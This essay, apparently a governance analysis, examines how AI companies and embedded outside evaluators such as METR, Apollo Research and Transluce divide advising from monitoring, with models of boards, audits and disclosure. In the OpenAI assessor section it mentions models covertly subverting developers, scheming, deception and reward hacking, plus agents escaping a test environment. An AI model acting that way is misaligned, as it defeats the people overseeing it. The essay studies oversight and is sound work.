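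The employees knew about the weakness and told the right people in time, but those people put the schedule ahead of their advice. If the employees had been able to delay the tests until the monitoring was running, the attack might not have happened. According to Constantin, OpenAI has since replayed the events with new monitoring software, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. That makes the employees' warning look even more justified, although the software is newer than anything the company had at the time, and its designers knew what to look for.

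This warning also looks better in hindsight because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others its executives rejected without any harm. Executives at a large AI company probably hear many warnings, and if one in fifty is serious, giving everyone who sends one the power to stop work would bring the company to a halt. That is a reason to limit who holds a veto and for how long, but not to let the people facing the deadline decide every objection.

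A credible veto can also make advice more welcome. Suppose that fixing the filter now would take a week, while a refusal on launch day would delay the launch by six weeks. A manager who cares only about her schedule will take the safety engineer's advice if she thinks the chance of a refusal is above one in six. If nobody in the company had a veto, she would save a week by ignoring his advice. She could also try to hide the filter's gap from him, but that is hard when he has worked in her team for six months.

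The person who gives the advice doesn't need to hold the veto. At OpenAI, safety staff advise and the SSC can refuse, so a manager can disagree with the committee and stay on good terms with the engineer who advised them. But the engineer's objection has to reach the committee, and the manager will then know who sent it. NASA's rule deals with part of this problem by sending every unresolved disagreement up, which makes passing one on routine rather than hostile. The rule also lets a manager proceed in the meantime, which suits AI less well because some decisions can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a model from its own website, but it can't call back a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded, or agents that have already left the test environment. For irreversible steps like these, a short automatic hold until someone outside the project has heard the objection would give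 safety staff most of the benefit of a veto and delay the project by a few days.

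## Can outside evaluators both assess an AI company and help it?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, saying the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both companies expect the evaluators to help them as well as scrutinize them. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators who work inside a company can verify that it keeps its safety commitments and identify its blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already given similar reasons for letting outsiders test its models.

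The filter manager would probably be grateful if an assessor told her privately that her tests didn't cover long conversations, but she might be less grateful if she read it in a public report.

### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator within a week. Accenture will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

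Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its sales. Because it relies so heavily on Claude, Accenture has a good reason to find out whether Claude is dangerous, but less reason to tell others. When Anthropic announced the evaluation, it said that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet.

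The arrangement with METR is much stronger. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

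Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The company worries that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it will generally try to share those details when an assessment depends on them.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

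Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier. An evaluator that needs approval to publish is closer to an adviser, however tough its review, because the company can keep the findings private.

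Under Anthropic's definition of independence, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is hard to fit into that definition because Anthropic pays it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. But METR needs a company's continued permission to do this work, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite it back, so METR can never be fully independent operationally.

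METR's embedded team also has to keep its work confidential from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets more than the team's independence, because the team still knows that its colleagues' projects depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before the September pledge and was separate from it. The reports are still the best available example of what an evaluator with a lot of access can tell the public.

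METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its researchers interviewed staff and saw internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

They could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of the August risk report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk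 of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

The public statement was arguably true, but it was more reassuring than the private one. Only someone who had read both could have noticed the difference, so an expert who tested only released models would have missed it.

The weakness is that readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the researchers could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it and make the risks worse.

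METR's assessments may well be useful even if the work behind them is unpublished. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, and investors still find their opinions useful. But auditors apply public standards, and in America a regulator inspects samples of their work. Nobody inspects METR's work, so readers have to go by its past behaviour.

METR has been willing to criticise a company that controlled its access, which is encouraging. In a May 2026 review, METR said that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risks didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic kept working with METR after the criticism.

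That review was also useful advice, because Anthropic could use it to design a better survey. If it did, METR would later be judging a survey it had helped to improve, which is a mild form of self-review. The threat would be more serious if METR had written the new questions itself, because an evaluator has more reason to defend its own design than its own criticism. An evaluator can explain why a test is inadequate without designing the replacement.

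### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments on 16 November, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. The four evaluators have quite different jobs.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. According to the terms that Zvi reproduces, they will examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers' intentions:

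- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for it;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- OpenAI could detect it from a model's reasoning.

This is the closest of the four to assurance, because Apollo has definite claims to check and will publish two reports on them. But three of the claims are that something didn't happen, which is difficult to prove. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that Apollo's access covers only specific models and periods. If Apollo finds nothing, it can give an opinion on those models and periods, but not on OpenAI's models in general.

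Apollo may also have to review some of its own work. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for hidden misbehaviour that OpenAI and Apollo developed together. If OpenAI cites those tests as evidence that its models don't subvert their developers, Apollo will be judging tests it helped to build. Apollo has also looked for weaknesses in one of OpenAI's services by attacking it before launch. The field is so small that a rule against any earlier collaboration might exclude most of the capable evaluators.

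METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will examine saved copies of the model, records of what the model did and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring software. Within that run, METR can choose what to look for, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR has no set of claims to confirm, so its assessment will be more like an inspection than an audit. Although this is monitoring, OpenAI can use whatever METR finds.

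OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than the wide survey of misbehaviour that METR proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring software, depends on further agreement. METR recently helped OpenAI stress-test that kind of software, so it might assess safeguards that its own findings had improved.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing what the task was meant to achieve). No accepted standard exists for how thorough such tests should be, so Transluce will have to use its own judgement, and a statement like "these tests should include longer conversations" is both a finding and advice.

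Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is mainly an adviser. Its researchers will help OpenAI watch training runs and fix problems in them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the primary audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm whose client might want to buy it still has a conflict of interest when it judges that client. The conflict matters much more if OpenAI later cites Goodfire's involvement as proof of independent scrutiny than if everyone treats Goodfire as a helper, in which case it matters little.

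| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main audience | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion | The public | Assurance |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI and the public | Monitoring by inspection |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests | OpenAI, its safety committee and the public | Between monitoring and advice |
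| Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | OpenAI's researchers | Advice |

### Who controls the assessment?

OpenAI and the assessor agree on the scope of each assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. The company's control over scope does most damage when its managers already know about a problem. Suppose there are ten areas in which a serious problem could lie, one of them has it, and an assessor has time to examine three. If the assessor chooses at random, it has a 30% chance of examining the right one. The chance is the same if the company chooses without knowing where the problem is, but falls to zero if the company knows and wants to hide it.

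Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a partial remedy, because readers will learn what Transluce wasn't allowed to examine but not what problems it might have found there.

OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary because the job could attract spies. But the company could use the same power to keep out a well-informed critic, so it would help if evaluators also disclosed how many of their staff the company had rejected.

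The rules on conversations probably matter most to someone like the filter manager. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. The manager therefore couldn't mention long conversations to Apollo without her superiors finding out, whereas at Anthropic she could walk over to METR's desks.

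To publish what an employee said in those conversations, Apollo also needs either a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it (an attestation) or independent proof. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a rumour in an official report could do unfair damage. It also does little harm when a claim is easy to test. If the manager says the filter fails in long conversations, Apollo could test it in some, provided the filter is within its scope, and publish the result without mentioning her. But if she says her director told her to drop the test, Apollo may have nothing to measure. It would then depend on OpenAI to confirm an accusation against one of its own executives.

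OpenAI can also ask for redactions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo and Transluce can say publicly how redactions affect their work. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model. OpenAI's worst known failure happened while it was testing models internally, so the restriction excludes some of the results the public would most like to see.

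Transluce will send those results, complete and unredacted, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. Reporting to the committee may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the SSC has had to rely largely on the executives for its information and will now receive a full report from people they don't employ. OpenAI doesn't pay those people either, and covers only their computing costs, equipment and workspace.

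The committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral judge of disputes, but it is still a better one than the executives whose work Transluce is assessing.

Transluce's announcement mentions no cooling-off period, a minimum wait before assessors can take a job at a company they assessed. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a client for a year if someone from the audit team becomes the client's finance chief. AI companies pay their researchers extremely well, so an assessor who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to assess it favorably. But some experts would refuse to assess a company if it meant they couldn't work there for years.

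### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly retreating from. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired at the same time, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after what Altman had promised, nobody had a good answer.

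Zvi complains that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems the most serious gap. An auditor could do this without a breakthrough in the science of AI, by comparing what staff did with OpenAI's written policies. Anthropic lists the same task among the main reasons for having embedded evaluators.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access and with information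 about how test results affect decisions to release a model.

The new arrangements are at least a large improvement on the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. The three of them spent at most 18 working days there between them, whereas six people from Apollo will have about 500 between them.

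The investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators therefore needed time to read the records and OpenAI staff to explain them, as well as permission to see them. Korbak's dismissal may make his successor less forthcoming.

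If assessors had enough access to read every Slack message, some employees would move their franker conversations elsewhere, where OpenAI's own managers couldn't see them either. That is a reason to limit how assessors use what they read, but it doesn't justify letting OpenAI decide which employees they may talk to.

The companies also choose their own assessors. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more flexible. OpenAI now has four evaluators, each working under different terms. If it renews the contracts of the most accommodating ones, the others will learn to be more accommodating too, even if no one tells them to.

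State law could take some of these decisions away from the companies. In 2025, California legislators considered AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813, under which the state would designate private bodies to certify developers. Enrolment or designation alone wouldn't stop an auditor from also selling advice to the company it audits. Legislators could ban auditors from selling certain services to those companies, as Congress did for financial auditors. The banned services might include designing a company's safety tests, building its monitoring software and writing its safety cases. Under such a ban, METR could still tell Anthropic why a survey was unconvincing, but Goodfire couldn't certify a training run that it had helped to fix.

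## How can the roles be separated while both still get the information they need?

Most published designs for overseeing risk assign advising and monitoring to the same people, who don't make the risky decisions, and add auditors to check on everyone. A company that wants to separate the two roles still has to decide what the advisers may tell the monitors.

### The three lines model

Banks and their regulators widely adopted the three lines model after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could use it. In the release example, the first line would be the filter manager and her superiors, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second would be lawyers, compliance staff and a risk team under a chief risk officer. They would help the manager plan her tests and also question whether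 the tests were good enough. Internal auditors, the third line, would check the work of the first two, perhaps by hiring outsiders to attack the filter.

The risk team therefore advises and monitors the same people, and may judge tests that it helped to plan. The auditors did not help plan those tests, so they can correct for the team's bias towards its own work. But the model does not make the manager any more willing to talk to the risk team than to a board that both advises and monitors.

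Schuett reports several criticisms of the model. Risk staff can grow too close to the people who bring in the profits, lack the skill to challenge them, or fail to realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. He thinks these criticisms deserve attention but don't undermine the model as a whole. However, he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Audits could have that effect by reassuring managers without making anything safer.

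His advice on staffing is harder to accept for this example. He argues that AI companies should generally avoid giving the risk team's duties to technical safety or policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. But a safety researcher is much more likely than a lawyer to ask about long conversations. A risk team without safety researchers would have to borrow some, and then need a rule about which of them could review the filter later.

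### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a similar division for companies with the most capable models. Its chapter on safety and security sets out four responsibilities:

- oversight of how the company assesses and reduces serious risks, which can go to a board committee or another independent body;
- ownership of the risks, which can go to the executives in charge of research or products;
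- support and monitoring, which can go to an executive such as a chief risk officer;
- assurance, which can go to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

Under this allocation, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development, so the head of the filter manager's division couldn't lead the people who question her tests. But because the Code makes support and monitoring a single responsibility, the same executive can still help the filter manager in spring and challenge her in autumn.

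Companies don't have to follow the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show in other ways that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing on 2 August 2026. A company that divides responsibilities differently isn't automatically breaking the law, but it may have to persuade the Commission that its arrangements are adequate.

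### SaferAI's framework and scores

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, proposed a more detailed structure in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The framework lists advice and challenge separately from both board oversight and audit. Risky decisions would be made by one group of people and advised on by another, because senior managers face deadlines and other short-term pressures. A chief risk officer would be accountable for how the company manages risk but would not own any of the risks. A central risk team would support this officer, advise managers, challenge their decisions and prepare information for the board.

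The chief risk officer would not be defending a decision of her own when the filter came up for release. But her team might well have advised on the filter, and only the auditors and the board could notice if the team judged it too leniently. Like the Code, this design separates advising more firmly from deciding than from monitoring.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses SaferAI's approach to score the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, the Emirati company G42 38%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%.

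OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but only 50% for challenging management, because its leaders can make decisions without the group. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic's later agreement with METR partly addresses this.

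A company that adopted the best governance practices found across the 12 would have scored 75%, so most of the missing practices already exist somewhere in the industry. But the scores cover written policies, which may differ from what companies do, and some of the policies have changed since. SaferAI also scored the policies against its own framework, and nobody has yet tested whether companies that follow it have fewer accidents.

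### One board with several duties

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, are more open to combining roles. They list six duties, of which one board may take on several: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping with risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethics principles, and hearing from whistleblowers.

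Some of these duties go well together. A board that has tried to break the filter during a risk assessment will know more when it considers the release. But if the same board later reviews how the company manages risk, it will be reviewing its own assessment. A member of the filter team might also hesitate to take a complaint to people who had spent the spring working with her manager.

Schuett and colleagues say more about how a board gets its information. A board of employees has contacts throughout the company, but executives can disband it. An outside board can have a contract that makes its decisions binding, but it takes longer to learn how the company works. The company may also withhold facts from the board or bury them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues suggest that members build relationships with a few trusted employees and check what they hear against other sources, such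 as internal auditors. Some members could also sit in on product teams' meetings. This would probably help them get information that the company hasn't filtered, unless the team started holding its franker discussions elsewhere.

A board also needs money that the company can't take away. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, gets its money through a trust that Meta funds several years in advance. That makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's budget.

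### Protecting safety teams like independent agencies

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes that AI companies protect their safety teams much as American law protects agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president needs a good reason to remove them. The Federal Reserve also funds itself with interest from securities it owns, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money.

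At the time, OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of SAG, who changed every year. The directors relied on SAG and the Preparedness team for the information they needed to check the chief executive. Caputo wanted the board to ratify appointments to both groups, and their members to be protected from removal and report directly to the board. A separate fund would pay for their work, so that standing up to the chief executive wouldn't threaten their livelihoods.

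These changes would make it safer for the two groups to give directors bad news. They would help the filter manager less, since she belongs to neither group. She might even be more guarded around colleagues who could speak directly to the board and whom her superiors couldn't remove.

Protecting individual members also isn't enough if executives can close the whole team, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Preparedness team in 2026. The protection would have to be in a document that executives can't change alone, such as the OpenAI Foundation's bylaws or an agreement with a state.

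Caputo accepts that independent teams would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products. He thinks they are worth having anyway because what is profitable for an AI company may not be good for the public. Even with such teams, he considers outside regulation necessary.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

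- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that any problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and makes sure that any problems get fixed.

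The committee is to receive reports from "the teams operating the controls" as well as from internal and external auditors. If companies honour this, directors will have several sources of information besides the chief executive. At Blue Bell, the laboratory's results reached the managers but not the directors.

None of the four commitments mentions advice or a power to stop a release. A committee could argue that it can't make sure a problem gets fixed unless it can hold back the model, while a company could read the same clause as a duty to ask for progress reports. The internal team and the committee are both responsible for making sure problems get fixed, so each might leave it to the other.

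The agreement doesn't require companies to use a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing.

### Two separate bodies

None of these designs settles how a monitor would learn about the filter's gap in long conversations. Suppose the company sets up an advisory council to help the manager and a board committee to check her evidence. If the two share no members or staff, nobody checks work they advised on. But if the council keeps what the manager tells it confidential, the committee has to find the gap without her help, as in Adams and Ferreira's two-board model.

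The council could tell the committee what to test without sharing its conversations with product teams. It might keep a list of tests for every filter, based on everything it hears from those teams, and add a test on long conversations. The committee would then run that test on every filter without knowing who had raised the issue. This works less well if the company has only one filter, because everyone can guess the source. If the council updates the list every three months, a new test may also come too late for a launch in three weeks.

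Two bodies need two sets of experts, who are scarce, and the manager has to explain her filter twice. The bodies can also disagree. If the council tells her that starting with vetted customers is enough, and the committee then refuses the launch, she will feel misled and may not consult the council next time. The council should therefore tell her at the start that its advice isn't approval.

### One body with separate people

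A safety department could assign two engineers to help product teams and two others to check their work. This is cheap and is the easiest change for a company that already has a risk team like the one in the three lines model.

The reviewers would still judge their colleagues' work, perhaps under a boss who had approved the advice. The manager has only slightly more reason to speak, since she can't know what the four engineers tell one another over lunch. A written rule against sharing helps only if she believes they follow it.

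When the advisers and reviewers disagree, the head of the department can settle the matter privately, and the board may never learn that anyone objected. The company could require both opinions to go to the board whenever they differ. But a single head can also assign every test to a named person, which makes it less likely that both groups will overlook one.

### Early advice, then review by other people

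The engineer could advise the manager until a fixed date, and then a reviewer who had no part in the design would take over. If the reviewer also works outside the engineer's department, this arrangement removes most of the self-review.

The manager has more reason to disclose a problem if she can get advice early, because a delay harms her less in spring. In the earlier disclosure example, she gained 6 from advice and lost 20 from a delay, so she kept quiet if a delay was likely. If she lost only 5 from a delay in spring, she would gain by speaking even if the delay was certain. Campos and colleagues similarly recommend doing most of the work on risk before the final training run, when there is less pressure to meet a release date.

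At the handover, the engineer could pass on a list of open problems and leave out those the team had fixed. The manager would then have a reason both to mention the gap and to fix it. But if she first suspected the gap three weeks before the launch, by then she could tell only the reviewer.

The reviewer also needs time to learn how the filter works, and may reject a design that the engineer recommended months before. The reviewer could make a late rejection less likely by setting the standard before the design work starts, such as the share of attacks the filter must stop, while keeping the exact tests secret.

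### A monitor with its own engineers

A board committee could employ engineers who have direct access to the model and its test records. These engineers could try long conversations themselves, even if the manager didn't mention them. The manager would also have more reason to disclose the gap, because the engineers might find it anyway. In the disclosure example, a 10% chance of discovery was enough reason to disclose when the company penalised concealing a known gap.

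Direct access matters most in a company with many layers of management. If bad news has to go through four managers, and each passes on 70% of what they hear, only 24% of it reaches the committee.

The committee's engineers avoid reviewing their own work as long as they report faults and leave the repairs to others. This is hard to keep up, because when the manager asks what they would do, telling her is the quickest way to make the model safer. She therefore still needs a separate adviser.

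If the company released ten models a year and each review took two engineers three weeks, the reviews would take 60 weeks of work a year, a little more than one full-time job. The engineers would also need computing power and regular practice at attacking models, which would add to the cost. Each engineer would also be another person who could leak the company's secrets.

If they disagree with the company's own safety staff about whether the filter fails, the two groups can rerun the test together. Rerunning it can't settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, so that would have to go to the committee.

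### One body with a duty to disclose

The cheapest option is to keep one body for both jobs and require managers to give it every test result and known weakness. A small company may have little choice if only two employees understand the filter.

This doesn't address self-review, and the duty doesn't cover a mere suspicion like the manager's. The company could make the duty more useful by having her answer specific questions in writing, such as which kinds of conversation her team hasn't tested. She could answer truthfully without accusing anyone or claiming to know that the filter fails.

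Having one body both advise and review saves the time two bodies would spend settling disagreements, but a mistake in its advice is likely to reappear in its review. An occasional outside audit would be a fairly cheap way to catch some of these mistakes.

The table compares the five arrangements. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested these arrangements against one another at AI companies.

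| Arrangement | Prevents self-review? | Manager's reason to speak | Main cost | When people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bodies | Yes, if they share no people | Strong with the adviser, weak with the monitor | Two sets of experts | The monitor decides, and the adviser may lose trust |
| One body, separate people | Partly | Slightly stronger than with one combined team | Low | The head may settle it out of the board's sight |
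| Early advice, then other reviewers | Mostly | Strong early, weak near the launch | Time for the handover | The reviewer decides, perhaps when changes are expensive |
| Monitor with its own engineers | Yes, if they don't design repairs | Silence is riskier | Scarce staff, computing and security | They repeat the test, and the committee judges the risk |
| One body with a duty to disclose | No | Penalties, mainly for hiding known facts | Lowest | There is no second opinion |

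### When each assumes that the other has checked

Schuett points out that a risk can go unmanaged because two teams each believe the other is dealing with it. Schuett and colleagues similarly worry that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board's work.

Adding a second body can therefore make things worse. Suppose one careful body finds 70% of serious gaps and misses 30%. Two equally careful bodies working independently would together miss only 9%. But if each relied on the other and searched half as hard, each would find 35%, and together they would miss about 42%. With these numbers, two bodies do better than one careful body only if each still finds more than about 45% of the gaps.

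Schuett would accept some duplicated work where the possible harm is catastrophic. To make sure that both bodies do the work, the company could keep a record of every required test, with the name of the person who ran it, the date and the result. Each body would also list what it had not examined. If the record for the filter had no name beside long conversations, the committee could order that test without the manager having to raise it. This would work only if someone had already thought to include long conversations among the required tests.
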